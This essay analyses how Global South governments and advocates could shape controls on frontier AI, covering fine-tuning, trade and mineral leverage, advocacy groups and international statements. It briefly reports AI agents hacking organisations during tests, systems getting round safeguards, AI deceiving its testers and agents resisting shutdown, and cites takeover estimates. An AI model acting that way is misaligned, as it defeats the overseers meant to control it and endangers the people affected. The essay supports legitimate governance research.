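A technique called low-rank adaptation made fine-tuning much cheaper. A model stores its weights in large grids. The developer freezes a grid and trains two thin grids whose product is added to it. A 4,096 by 4,096 grid holds about 16.8 million weights, while two thin grids of 4,096 by 8 hold a total of 65,536, or 1/256 as many. A later version of the technique cut the memory needed to fine-tune one large model from more than 780 gigabytes to 48, little enough for a single high-end chip.

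Abungu and colleagues worry that developers in India or Singapore could use such methods to turn an open model into a powerful and misaligned one. Much of their evidence concerns imitation, where a small model is trained on a larger one's answers. Vicuna, for example, was trained on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations and scored 92 per cent as high as ChatGPT when GPT-4 marked the answers. In more careful tests, such models mostly copied ChatGPT's confident style and were much less accurate on facts.

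That limitation matters less now, because developers can start from a far better model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at maths and programming. The best open models, mostly Chinese, now trail the best closed ones by months. India also has the people to adapt them, having come second for AI talent in a 2023 ranking of 62 countries. Kenya came last in the overall ranking.

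Governments could require developers who fine-tune the most advanced models to assess the risks and report any problems. For fine-tuned models about as capable as the originals, Abungu and colleagues also want built-in monitoring, a controlled release and, if the risk looks severe, official approval. Reporting could work for established companies, but built-in monitoring won't work once a model is released openly, because anyone with the weights can remove it.

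This claim has held up best as a description of the danger, but it gives India little leverage. Developers elsewhere, such as in Poland or Canada, can fine-tune the same model, and an Indian rule would not bind them. The company's decision whether to publish the weights matters more. India's government also wants open models for its own industry, so it would probably be reluctant to restrict them.

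### Climate talks and drug patents

The fourth claim rests on past diplomacy rather than on how companies train AI. Developing countries secured decisions by consensus at UNCTAD, the UN trade body, and pushed for fairer reviews of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons and then became an influential advocate for disarmament. Abungu and colleagues think developing countries have the most influence when they share a narrative about what the problem is, who caused it and what should happen next.

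The first detailed case is climate change. Many developing countries argued that cutting emissions would slow their growth and that rich countries had caused most of the problem. At the Paris conference in 2015, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that climate justice required leaving poorer countries room to grow. India was the world's third-largest emitter and planned to keep burning coal to reduce poverty. The Paris Agreement then called on developed countries to lead with absolute cuts across their whole economies, but only encouraged developing countries to move towards such targets.

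Abungu and colleagues have "no doubt" that this pressure made a big difference. It probably helped to protect the principle, which governments had already agreed in 1992. But Paris weakened the division between rich countries and the rest by asking every country for a pledge, whereas the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had set binding targets only for rich countries. India also wasn't alone in influencing the agreement. The United States, which had the most power to wreck it, got the clause on rich countries' cuts softened at the last minute from "shall" to "should".

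India's leverage in the Paris climate talks came largely from its coal use. Its emissions were large and growing, so a deal that left it out would have achieved much less. India doesn't yet have comparable leverage over AI, because the United States and China could limit most frontier training without it.

The second case is about medicines. The World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, required patents to last at least 20 years. As HIV killed huge numbers of people in Africa, South Africa led developing countries in arguing that public health mattered more than patents. In 2001 African governments and 17 others, including Brazil and India, took the issue to the WTO. That November, at Doha, all WTO members agreed that governments could issue compulsory licences and choose the grounds for them. These licences let another company make a patented drug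 without the patent owner's consent. A 2003 decision let countries without drug factories import drugs made under these licences.

Doha is a better example of a narrative changing the rules, but the conditions were unusually good. WTO members decide by consensus, so rich countries needed developing countries' agreement to start a new round of trade talks. Indian companies could already make the drugs, and one of them, Cipla, had offered AIDS treatment for about $350 a year when brand-name versions cost more than $10,000. The American government had itself threatened to override an antibiotic patent weeks before Doha, after the anthrax attacks.

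There is no such alternative supplier for frontier AI. A patent describes the invention, so a competent chemist can often copy a drug once the law allows it. But companies keep the weights of closed models secret, and a licence to copy them would be useless without the file. Even for medicines, the 2003 import system was so cumbersome that hardly any country used it.

In both cases, developing countries also wanted looser obligations, with more room to emit and fewer restrictions on copying drugs. To back limits on frontier AI, they would have to support tighter obligations, mostly on other countries' companies. The precedents show that developing countries can weaken or reshape a rule when they act together, but are less useful as evidence that these countries could impose one on the United States.

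### If AI becomes essential for development

Abungu and colleagues themselves warn that governments might adopt the narrative that highly capable AI is crucial for development. They cite a report that projected that AI could double growth rates in countries such as the United States and China by 2035, and argued that even a fraction of that increase would transform African economies.

Governments that believed this might support weaker international rules, relax privacy law to attract companies that want training data, and keep data labelling cheap. Together these choices would make it easier for someone to build and release misaligned AI. The climate case supports the warning quite well, because the argument that poor countries need room to grow can be made about AI almost unchanged. Nigeria came close to making that argument when it attacked "paranoia" at the UN in 2026.

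Abungu and colleagues want the narrative treated with more nuance. Its obvious weak point is that a maths tutor that works by text message, or a weather forecast for farmers, doesn't need a system that can outplan its makers. A government can want much more AI in its schools and clinics and still support limits on the most capable models. That position would become harder to hold if only frontier models could deliver something poor countries badly needed, such as a malaria vaccine.

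### Using markets to set conditions

*The Essential Convergence* (2026), a report by the Mumbai think tank Strategic Foresight Group, argues that countries can gain leverage as buyers of AI. The group launched it in Geneva on 6 July, the day the Global Dialogue opened. The report calls rules for developers "supply-side governance" and points out that these depend on a few governments, mainly those of the countries where the developers work. Under demand-side governance, an importing country sets safety conditions for any AI that operates in its market. It could require risk assessments, certificates or insurance, and refuse to buy systems that fall short.

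The countries have different strengths. The report describes Brazil and South Africa as large emerging markets, and the United Arab Emirates as a major investor in AI infrastructure. ORF Middle East says the largest and fastest-growing user bases for frontier systems are in India, Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and nearby markets. The four named countries have a combined population of more than two billion.

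Brazil has shown that a large market can change an AI company's behaviour. In 2024 its data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI. Meta switched off some AI features in Brazil, then promised clearer notices and an easier way to opt out, and the authority lifted the ban. Meta changed how it treated Brazilians' data but kept developing its models.

How much a coalition can demand depends on what its market is worth. A company that cares only about profit will comply if

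s × P > C

where P is its annual profit, s is the share it earns in the coalition's countries, and C is the yearly cost of complying. With made-up costs, and an annual profit of $20 billion:

| Demand | Cost to the company | Share of profit needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over test results and incident reports | $20 million | 0.1% |
| Let outsiders test every model before release | $1 billion | 5% |
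| Stop frontier training for a year | $15 billion | 75% |

A coalition of middle-income countries might well win the first demand and perhaps the second, but it could not win the third. The prime minister of Barbados wants an off switch for every AI system the country buys, but Barbados could hardly insist on any condition alone.

Many users in these countries pay AI companies little or nothing, so their governments have less leverage than their populations would suggest. They still have more than the companies' current profits there would suggest, because companies also want future customers. In late 2025, OpenAI gave users in India a free year of a paid ChatGPT plan, which suggests it valued them for more than what they were already paying.

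The larger problem for existential risk is that market rules apply to products. In the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked other organisations during testing, before anyone could buy the models involved. A buyer could have prevented that only by setting conditions on how the company handles unreleased models. For instance, it could refuse to buy the company's chatbot unless outsiders can inspect its testing. Such conditions would be far harder to enforce than a ban on an unsafe product, and companies would resist them more.

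The report combines these tools with a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) lists its five parts:

- an accord against AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction or that could irreversibly escape human control
- a protocol with common standards for identifying and managing frontier risks
- an exchange for reports of incidents and near misses
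- an insurance facility whose members would demand high safety standards
- a "two-key" rule, under which the most dangerous scientific models need approval from both the developer and an independent body

Importing countries could start the incident exchange themselves, but the two-key rule needs the cooperation of the governments of the countries where developers are based. Insurance could discourage a company from causing a large cyberattack, but nobody could collect on a policy against extinction, so premiums wouldn't reflect that risk.

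The report also suggests why some governments avoid discussing extreme risks. It says perceptions of risk vary with how far a country has developed or used AI. If that is right, concern should grow as AI spreads, and so should the market that gives these countries their leverage.

### Withholding minerals

ICT4Peace, which co-hosted the launch, says the report's demand-side tools include minerals. ORF Global (2026) argues that critical minerals and large numbers of users should let Global South countries act for themselves instead of being "mere bystanders". Critical minerals are materials that advanced technology needs and whose supply is easy to disrupt. *AI Governance and the Geopolitics of Extraction* gives silicon, lithium, cobalt and the 17 rare earth elements as examples. IIED's *Energy-defence-AI convergence spurs demand for critical minerals* says data centres also need a lot of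 copper.

Export limits can work. Arizona State University (2026) reports that prices of two rare earths used in magnets rose sharply after China restricted exports. New mines take 10 to 15 years to develop, so buyers can't quickly replace a large supplier. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, has also restricted exports, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The British Academy's *Rewriting the rules* says the EU gets 71 per cent of its platinum from South Africa.

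China's position is much stronger than Congo's because China also processes minerals. Arizona State University calls processing capacity the binding constraint, since refineries are complex and expensive. If a country only mines ore, its restrictions may hurt refiners in China before they affect anyone in California. Buyers can also redesign products to use less of a scarce material, which the Atlantic Council considers an underused method.

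Mineral exports are a poorly targeted way to influence AI. Most cobalt goes into batteries, so an embargo would hit makers of cars and phones first. AI companies could probably outbid them. If a $30,000 chip contained $50 worth of a mineral, a tenfold rise in the mineral's price would add only 1.5 per cent to the chip's cost. An exporter would have to cut off supplies almost completely to slow frontier training, and would lose income long before that.

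### Whether a coalition could hold

A coalition of buyers or exporters is hard to hold together because each member may gain more by making its own deal. If Brazil, India and Malaysia all demand inspections of data centres, the first to drop the demand will probably attract the next investment. Mineral exporters are also offered separate deals. The EU alone has signed partnerships on raw materials with 16 resource-rich countries.

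India's choices matter most, because it has by far the largest market. CircleID's *AI*, an opinion article about the New Delhi summit, criticizes the Global South for being good at rhetoric but avoiding collective action. During the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies for AI, from minerals to chips. Joining was reasonable for a government that wants American chips, but it makes India less likely to threaten the companies that use them.

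Dependence also gives suppliers a way to retaliate. SAIIA's *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?* describes the Global South as supplying data and demand while others own the infrastructure and set its rules. If a government has moved its tax records and hospital systems onto an American cloud service, its threat to shut the provider out isn't very believable. Open models reduce this dependence, since nobody can withdraw a file that a ministry has already downloaded, but they also make frontier risks harder to contain.

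Even a united coalition might use its leverage for goals other than reducing catastrophic risk. Congo's prime minister, for example, mentioned cobalt at the UN while asking for AI infrastructure. A minister who could win either a new data centre or stricter testing of AI models for deception would usually choose the data centre, because voters can see it. Advocates therefore have to persuade these governments to make reducing catastrophic risk one of their demands.

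The demands most likely to survive are those that cost companies little and help the buying country this year. A group of large markets could ask for the same incident reports and test results that companies already give American or European regulators, in one common format. No member would lose much investment by asking, and a company would find it awkward to justify giving India less information than Germany about the same model. This would give the governments evidence they now lack for deciding whether to ask for more, although it would not stop a dangerous training run.

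## How advocates have reached governments

A government is more likely to ask an AI company for test results if someone has explained to its officials what to ask for. Over the past few years, researchers and campaigners have tried to do this in the Global South by training people, commenting on draft policies and holding events alongside AI summits. Only some of them want to talk about extinction, and those who do have mostly reached students, researchers and other advocates. The groups with the best access to governments tend to work on other problems.

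### Research and training groups

The ILINA Program in Kenya has been unusually open about wanting to change governments' minds. Its *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, a list of questions for prospective fellows, includes how to get Global South governments "to be more concerned" about existential risks from highly capable AI and what levers those governments could use to influence AI development. Cecil Abungu, who led the 2023 and 2024 papers on leverage and vulnerability, coordinates the programme. LawAI's staff profile, *Cecil Abungu*, lists a doctorate in progress at Cambridge and law degrees from Nairobi and Harvard.

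ILINA tries to influence policy mainly by training young Africans. It pays them to do research and helps them into careers in the field. Manifund's fundraising appeal *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* says some former participants have joined top fellowships and leading AI governance organisations, but gives no numbers. Grace Chege was on the 2025 Brookings panel, which gave ILINA an audience at a Washington think tank, but ILINA's influence on ministries in Nairobi is harder to see.

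CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, trains officials through a fellowship. Two groups of policymakers and regulators had completed it by January 2026, according to CIPIT's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Fellowship Wrap up Ceremony* (2026). CIPIT describes the subject as AI policy and governance in general, so the graduates may have spent little time on loss of control. An advocate who wanted to brief Kenyan regulators on that risk could reasonably ask CIPIT for an afternoon on the course.

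South Africa has two comparable groups, both in Cape Town. AI Safety South Africa hosted a fellowship on cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can work well with each other and with people. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes projects such as a test of whether AI agents know when to share private information. The fellowship trains technical researchers rather than officials.

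The other group, the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security at the University of Cape Town, does want to influence policy. The university's *Impact & Outcomes* lists training for more than 20 researchers and "tangible influence" on policy in at least two African countries, but doesn't name the countries or the policies. The hub's funders announced it only in September or October 2025, so these may be targets rather than results.

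In Latin America and Asia, the most visible groups work on AI governance broadly. ITS Rio in Brazil, Digital Futures Lab in India and the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras study how people use AI and what goes wrong. Asuntos del Sur, a Latin American organisation, co-hosted an online event alongside the Global Dialogue in July 2026, according to the Internet Society's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The event's title presented AI safety as a way to build "technical sovereignty".

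Training programmes that measure success by the jobs their graduates get can overstate how much they help governments in the Global South. ML4Good, which has run more than 20 short courses in ten countries, says about 150 of its roughly 400 alumni work in relevant jobs. Its founder names the EU's AI Office and the British AI safety institute among their employers. If the best graduates from Nairobi or Cape Town also take jobs in Brussels or London, their own ministries gain little, at least directly.

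### Comments on draft policies

Many governments invite comments on a draft AI policy before they finish it. An advocate can write a submission with few resources and without an office in the capital. One advocate spent six to eight months helping to draft recommendations and statements for institutions in several countries, including Chile, Lesotho and Malaysia, and for the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. The advocate argues that so few people do this work that one good submission can shape how a ministry sees a risk. That is plausible for a ministry with one or two officials who follow AI, but a changed policy would be better evidence than the argument alone.

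Many of the comments governments receive concern rights. In August 2026 CIPESA, an African digital rights group, sent detailed recommendations on Kenya's draft AI policy, asking for stronger human rights protections and a closer fit with regional and international rules (Kambua, 2026, *CIPESA Urges Kenya to Align and Strengthen Its Draft AI Policy*). Kenya was also working on an AI strategy and a proposed AI law, so a group that missed one consultation might still influence another.

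Advocates have more influence when they help write a policy than when they comment on it. A committee member can explain a clause, answer objections to it and notice if someone deletes it, while a written submission may go unread. Liz Orembo, who wrote about deployment risk for Tech Policy Press, sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, so she can argue in person for attention to that risk. Advocates concerned mainly with extinction may have to make their case in writing.

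### Events beside the summits

AI Safety Connect holds meetings at the AI summits and the UN General Assembly, roughly every six months. Its founders, Nicolas Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes, want more countries to take part in work on frontier AI safety. The first meeting was in Paris in February 2025. *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a second meeting that September, with a keynote by Yoshua Bengio.

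The third, in New Delhi in February 2026, drew about 250 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society, according to Lokmat Times' *AI Safety Connect convenes 250 global leaders in New Delhi* (2026). It included workshops, demonstrations of safety tools and nine panels. Hodes complained that the word "safety" kept disappearing from the titles of AI summits and said the group aimed to put it back. Bengio warned that AI would be able to do most human cognitive tasks within years.

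The Lokmat Times names seven speakers besides the hosts, and only one, the former Indian official Amitabh Kant, came from the Global South. Kant talked mostly about making AI useful to women, farmers and students. The other speakers included the Dutch prime minister and the director of the EU's AI Office. Dozens of people from poorer countries may have been in the audience, but the most prominent places went to people from rich countries.

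A ministerial panel three days later, which closed what the Indian government called the International AI Safety Coordination track, had a better mix of speakers. Ministers from Singapore and Malaysia joined the head of the OECD, a World Bank vice-president and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on extreme risks. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) shows how differently the panellists saw the subject.

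When the moderator asked Malaysia's minister, Gobind Singh Deo, about a regional safety network, he talked about online fraud, deepfakes and harm to children and older people, and said that rules are only "strong on paper" without an agency to enforce them. He also wanted institutions with the expertise to prepare for the next generation of technology. Tallinn, who spoke later, said the main danger was the race between leading AI companies to build superintelligence, and called for a slowdown. An advocate could build on Deo's remark about institutions, since an agency that can enforce rules on deepfakes could later take on frontier AI.

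The Government of India's short account of the session mentions fast-moving frontier AI but leaves out Tallinn's call for a slowdown. Advocates got a hearing from ministers at the side events, but Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) concluded that the summit as a whole had moved away from safety as its organising idea.

Organizers of side events can also help by paying for people to attend. The MAP-AI initiative, which works on wider participation in AI governance, covered travel to New Delhi for four dozen academics and civil society experts, according to the Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026*. MAP-AI is not a campaign about existential risk, but funding travel may be more useful than adding another famous speaker, because it lets a researcher from Lusaka, for example, talk to several governments in one week.

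### A research network and a youth report

Five organisations also launched the Global South AI Safety Research Network at the New Delhi summit, announcing it on stage as the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. The founders were Digital Futures Lab, ITS Rio, the centre at IIT Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance and the International Innovation Corps. Urvashi Aneja, who runs Digital Futures Lab, said many Global South countries were unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. The network would collect evidence of what AI does in practice and use it for "collective advocacy".

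It had unusually good access to a government. Abhishek Singh, of the Indian government's AI programme, said at the launch that his team had discussed the idea with Aneja months earlier. Kenya's technology envoy, a UN official and representatives of Microsoft and the Gates Foundation also spoke, according to Digital Watch.

Aneja announced five projects for the first year:

- tests of AI in many languages
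- a classification of gender-related harms
- guidance for governments that buy AI
- better evaluation methods, including work on labour markets
- evaluations of AI for health workers

None of the projects is about loss of control. Some could still help reduce that risk, because a government that learns to demand evidence before it buys a health chatbot might later demand evidence about a frontier model. But the network's founders did not present the projects that way. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras warned that several safety networks were starting at once, in Africa, China and through the UN, and asked them to coordinate instead of competing. Officials in a small ministry would probably agree, since the networks may all want to meet with the same person.

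Encode, an international youth organisation, addressed rich governments instead. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, Podar, Baffour and colleagues set out what those governments should do for the Global South in *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*. The signatories came from India, Ghana, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Bangladesh, Lebanon, Uzbekistan and Kenya, and the full author list adds two Americans.

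They mainly argue that a gap in one country's rules can hurt everyone. They cite Chinese infant formula contaminated with melamine, which harmed about 300,000 children in 2008 and led 24 countries to impose bans. They also cite the export of toxic waste to countries with weak environmental laws, which eventually led to the Basel Convention. Both examples support international rules, but the waste trade also shows that the harm often stays in the poorer country, so a rich government might not feel much urgency about it.

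Podar and colleagues wanted a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons, guidelines for using AI in development, human rights assessments, tests for bias in language and culture, and help setting up AI safety institutes. They did not make loss of control a separate objective, but two of their other requests would be useful against a dangerous frontier model. They asked rich countries' safety institutes to share evaluations with Global South governments before companies deploy a system, and to agree on emergency procedures with the most vulnerable countries.

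The Encode report is easier to check than most advocacy because it sets deadlines. It recommends a feasibility study on new safety institutes within six months, a funded plan within a year and groundwork by the end of the second year, which would be early 2027. Even if an African institute opened in 2027, that would be weak evidence of the report's influence, because other groups have also asked for one.

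### Who pays for the work

Much of the known funding comes from rich countries, some of it from donors who were already worried about AI. Open Philanthropy, an American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $294,000 for Abungu to organise a fellowship for students and recent graduates in English-speaking Africa. The fellowship covered effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be a priority. ILINA later used Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, to raise money for $12,000 stipends. At one point it was $79,950 short of its goal, enough for six more fellows. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) receives donations on ILINA's behalf.

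AI Safety Connect's supporters included the Future of Life Institute, the Minderoo Foundation and Sympatico Ventures, an investment firm. Founders of all three spoke that week. The Future of Life Institute's Tallinn sat on the ministerial panel, Sympatico's Eileen Donahoe moderated it, and Minderoo's Andrew Forrest gave an opening address at the main event.

The British and Canadian governments fund the African hub in Cape Town through Britain's foreign ministry and IDRC, a Canadian development agency, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security*. IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* says that the hub will help represent African priorities in international debates. Microsoft also made commitments on infrastructure investment and data sharing at the research network's launch, according to Digital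 Watch.

All of this influences which questions the advocates study, though it doesn't make them wrong. ILINA's list includes the question of how to make governments more concerned, which presupposes that they should be. A fellow could still conclude that a government was right to rank the danger low, but the list doesn't encourage that conclusion. Officials can reasonably allow for this when reading ILINA's work, but they should also remember that AI companies may prefer research on language gaps to research on limiting their training runs.

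Foreign money is also a political problem. People in India have asked whether the country was considering a safety institute only because the West wanted one, and a grant from the British government or an American foundation makes that suspicion easier to spread. Many of these groups would probably close if they refused such money. They could more practically protect themselves by publishing their donors' names and taking funds from several sources with different interests. Money from a local university or government would help most, where it exists.

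Tallinn's financial interest is harder to determine because, as an investor in Anthropic, he could gain from rules that burden smaller competitors but lose money if governments slowed the leading companies.

### Whether to name the risk

Advocates disagree about what to say when they meet officials. Some describe the danger in terms of issues the officials already care about, such as sovereignty, jobs or security. Others think they should say plainly that AI could cause human extinction.

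An advocate who leads AI safety work in Nigeria and talks to government officials there reports that the language of existential risk "lands poorly" because it sounds to them abstract, Western and like someone else's problem. Officials respond at once to the fear of a second economic colonisation, in which Nigerian workers and data create value that goes to San Francisco. The advocate doesn't see framing the issue this way as giving up on extreme risk, because a policymaker who understands misuse and failures of oversight can protect Nigerians and will have more to contribute to international negotiations.

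Other officials use similar language unprompted. At an African round table in New Delhi, Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said that bad outcomes would include AI that creates dependency and takes African data while the value goes elsewhere (summarized in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action*, 2026). An advocate who starts with these concerns doesn't need to persuade Thigo that they matter.

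Literal translation is also a problem. In *Epistemic Exclusion of the Hausa Language in AI Safety*, a translator describes how hard it was to make a flyer about AI safety for schoolchildren in northern Nigeria. Hausa had no settled words for some of the main ideas, so the translator borrowed terms or used the nearest phrase, which often failed to convey the meaning. Advocates may have to coin terms for the risk before they can talk about it directly.

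The best argument for translating is that many useful policies don't require anyone to believe in extinction. A minister can support incident reports because of fraud, and the reports will still record an AI agent that escapes its controls. Some research also supports the approach. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the think tank CeSIA, cites a report that suggests people may come to worry about AI through problems they already care about, such as job losses or mental health. Segerie wants far more research on this, because hardly anyone has studied which arguments lead a cabinet adviser who worries about cyberattacks to worry about loss of control.

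The drawback is that governments may solve only the problem they were told about. An official who hears that AI threatens sovereignty will naturally want to build national data centres and models, which does nothing to control the most dangerous systems and could add to the AI race. Segerie saw something like this in Europe after the release of Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability worried governments in 2026. The release helped raise concern about cyberattacks, but officials mostly didn't go on to consider other risks, and the EU's push for sovereignty seemed to make safety a lower priority.

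A government can also easily drop a policy if nobody there knows the reason for it. Officials who later learn that the advocate's real worry was extinction may feel misled, which would be especially damaging where people already suspect a foreign agenda.

Others think advocates are hiding a danger that most officials have never heard of. Gabriel Alfour designed a campaign for ControlAI, which asks legislators to act on extinction risk. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) argues that policy organisations worry too much about respectability because they think officials need persuading, when most officials lack the information.

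Segerie agrees. The 2026 essay describes four levels of engagement for a policymaker:

- Level 0: knows that serious people think there is a big problem
- Level 1: believes that AI poses an existential risk
- Level 2: actively pushes for measures to reduce it
- Level 3: pushes for them even at some cost, or alone

In Segerie's experience, meetings with senior policymakers typically start below Level 0. A reader proposed eight finer levels that separate private concern from public statements, and Segerie accepted the change. The distinction is useful because a minister may be worried but say nothing, which an outsider would mistake for ignorance.

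Segerie's main example is the joint submission from about ten organisations, which named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks, because they hoped this would help them gain access. CeSIA spent two weeks deciding whether to sign, asked the others to name the risks, and eventually sent its own submission. Segerie calls the others' choice defensible and admits that CeSIA once removed the page about risks from its website, which now looks like a mistake.

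The case for naming extinction risk is strongest when many advocates face the same choice. Each group may be right that blunt language would make its own letter less effective. But if they all leave out extinction, an official who reads every letter will conclude that no serious organisation is worried about it, which gives the next group even more reason not to mention it.

Bluntness also has drawbacks. Segerie concedes that organisations that only campaign hit a "glass ceiling" in international institutions, and that it can make sense to hold back in a first meeting. An advocate who talks about extinction to a health ministry with no money may not get a second meeting. A government that accepts the warning might decide that it needs to get superintelligence before its rivals do. Segerie answers a similar objection by suggesting that advocates bring a concrete request, so that an alarmed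 government has something useful to do.

How much advocates need to explain about extinction risk depends on what they are asking for. A country can test chatbots in Hausa or set up an incident team for other reasons. But limits on training runs in California bring a Nigerian minister no visible benefit at home and may annoy a powerful supplier, so a minister who hasn't heard that the limits are mainly meant to prevent extinction will probably trade them away.

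The setting also matters. The advocate who found that existential language failed with Nigerian officials also helps run courses on alignment, oversight failures and catastrophic risk, which some policymakers attend. Participants reportedly ask why nobody had told them about this before. They chose to attend, so they were probably more receptive, but a course also gives people time to connect an unfamiliar danger to things they know. The African Union has also warned the UN about AI that deceives its testers, using language that advocates often assume such institutions will reject.

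### What evidence there is of an effect

Most of the evidence comes from advocates describing their own work. They know what happened in private meetings, but they also want to believe the meetings mattered, and often need to convince donors that they did. Segerie's essay quotes an account in which some policymakers were "shaken" after an AI Safety Connect event. The account may well be true, but it doesn't identify the policymakers or describe what they did next.

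The clearest recent success Segerie reports comes from Canada. Samuel Buteau, a ControlAI campaigner, got members of parliament from several parties to sign a public statement about the risk, and a series of hearings on superintelligence followed. Anyone can verify the signatures and hearings, but it is harder to prove that the campaign caused the hearings. Canada also has a strong AI research community and a parliament used to lobbying, so the same method might work less well in Zambia or Bolivia.

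Segerie also draws on research by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla on deep canvassing, in which campaigners go door to door, listen to people and exchange personal stories. By Segerie's account, conversations of about ten minutes changed attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. If views follow a bell curve, that would move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. If 100 out of 1,000 officials were worried enough to act, the same shift would raise the number to about 115.

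Segerie concludes that a single half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff will achieve almost nothing, and that advocates must repeat themselves. The canvassing study is a poor guide to such meetings. Canvassers mostly asked voters about subjects they already had opinions on, whereas an official who has never heard of loss of control might learn something important in ten minutes. Even a fully convinced minister, though, may lose the argument in cabinet. The average effect also matters less in government than in an election, because one determined prime minister can do more than many slightly worried civil servants.

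If one conversation has a small effect, ten conversations won't necessarily have ten times that effect. Repetition may still be worthwhile, since officials forget and change jobs. Segerie's better argument for repetition is that people take a problem more seriously when they hear about it from several independent sources.

Advocates are outnumbered. Segerie cites a count of 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society. AI safety governance has about 500 people outside technical research, and fewer than five of the field's core organisations spend any time on the UN. These figures show how little lobbying advocates have done, but not how well more of it would work, and the meeting count covers only Europe.

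Segerie's argument for more advocacy also applies less clearly to the Global South. It relies partly on researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a strong international agreement, with real enforcement and a slowdown, would cut the chance of an AI takeover from about 45 per cent to 7 per cent. Greenblatt later raised the second figure to about 19 per cent. The detailed plan Greenblatt helped write depends on a deal between the United States and China by 2029. Convincing a minister in Ghana would help only if Ghana's government could press those two countries, probably as part of a coalition.

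Good evidence that advocates influenced a policy would include a dated draft from before the advocacy that lacked a particular measure, a submission that asked for it, and a later draft that contained it. The strongest evidence would involve an unusual request, such as a duty on suppliers to report any AI agent that resists shutdown. If the government then adopted almost the same wording, coincidence would be unlikely. Committee minutes or an interview with the official who made the change would help rule out other sources, such as a foreign law or a recent scandal.

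Anyone can test this in Kenya by comparing the requests in CIPESA's submission with the final AI policy. But if the policy ends up closer to African Union guidelines, the drafters may have planned that anyway. CIPESA's *Kenya’s 2027 Elections Will Test Its Commitment to Digital and Media Rights* reports a more specific result from outside AI, in which civil society persuaded parliament to withdraw a proposed amendment on the liability of social media administrators. The withdrawal is a definite event, but the claim that civil society caused it is CIPESA's own, and supporting parliamentary records would make it more convincing.

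Advocates could also test their briefings with a simple experiment. A group planning to brief 40 officials could draw lots to choose which 20 to meet first. Six months later, it could compare how often the two halves had raised loss of control in speeches, written questions or draft policies. With so few people the result would be rough, but it would be better evidence than thank-you emails from officials.

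The hardest effect to measure is preparation for a crisis. Segerie argues that an alarming event changes policy only if officials already understand what it means and know what to do about it. If so, a briefing might have no visible effect for a year, then matter a great deal within a week. Researchers could test this by comparing how governments responded to the hacking incidents of summer 2026, depending on whether their officials had attended briefings beforehand. The comparison would be imperfect, since the officials who attended may have been the ones who already cared.

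## Which governments have backed controls on frontier AI

The signatories of international statements are public, whereas private briefings leave few traces. The three main international statements on the dangers of frontier AI are the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" of 21 September 2026 and the Paris Call for AI Security of 9 November 2026. None is binding. The signatories asked for more each time, but fewer Global South governments were among the first to sign.

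### What the signatories asked for

The governments at Bletchley Park gave the bluntest warning, writing that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They listed problems of control among the causes. But they agreed only to study the risks together, develop policies suited to each country and meet again, and they urged companies to test their models.

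The leaders who signed the September call used milder language but asked for more. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), does not mention catastrophe or extinction. It treats loss of control as having partly begun, citing AI systems that got round safeguards during tests and broke into real computer systems. The signatories insisted that AI stay under "human direction, oversight and control".

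They wanted companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They wanted governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure every region has access to expertise and trusted testing. They also wanted UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability levels.

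Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison describes an ambition, since IAEA inspectors work under treaties and the September signatories only asked states to "explore" the idea. The Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out that the call creates no agency, sets no thresholds and makes no test compulsory. It also asks companies for mandatory testing, although only a government can make a test mandatory. The leaders did not ask anyone to slow down, although Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for a slowdown nine days earlier.

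The Paris Call is the most detailed of the three, and AI companies signed it alongside governments. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account. The signatories promised a common framework for testing advanced models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They also promised to publish non-sensitive results in a shared public database and to strengthen early warnings about serious incidents. Developers promised to let qualified outsiders evaluate their systems and to build in ways to interrupt them. Governments promised protected channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

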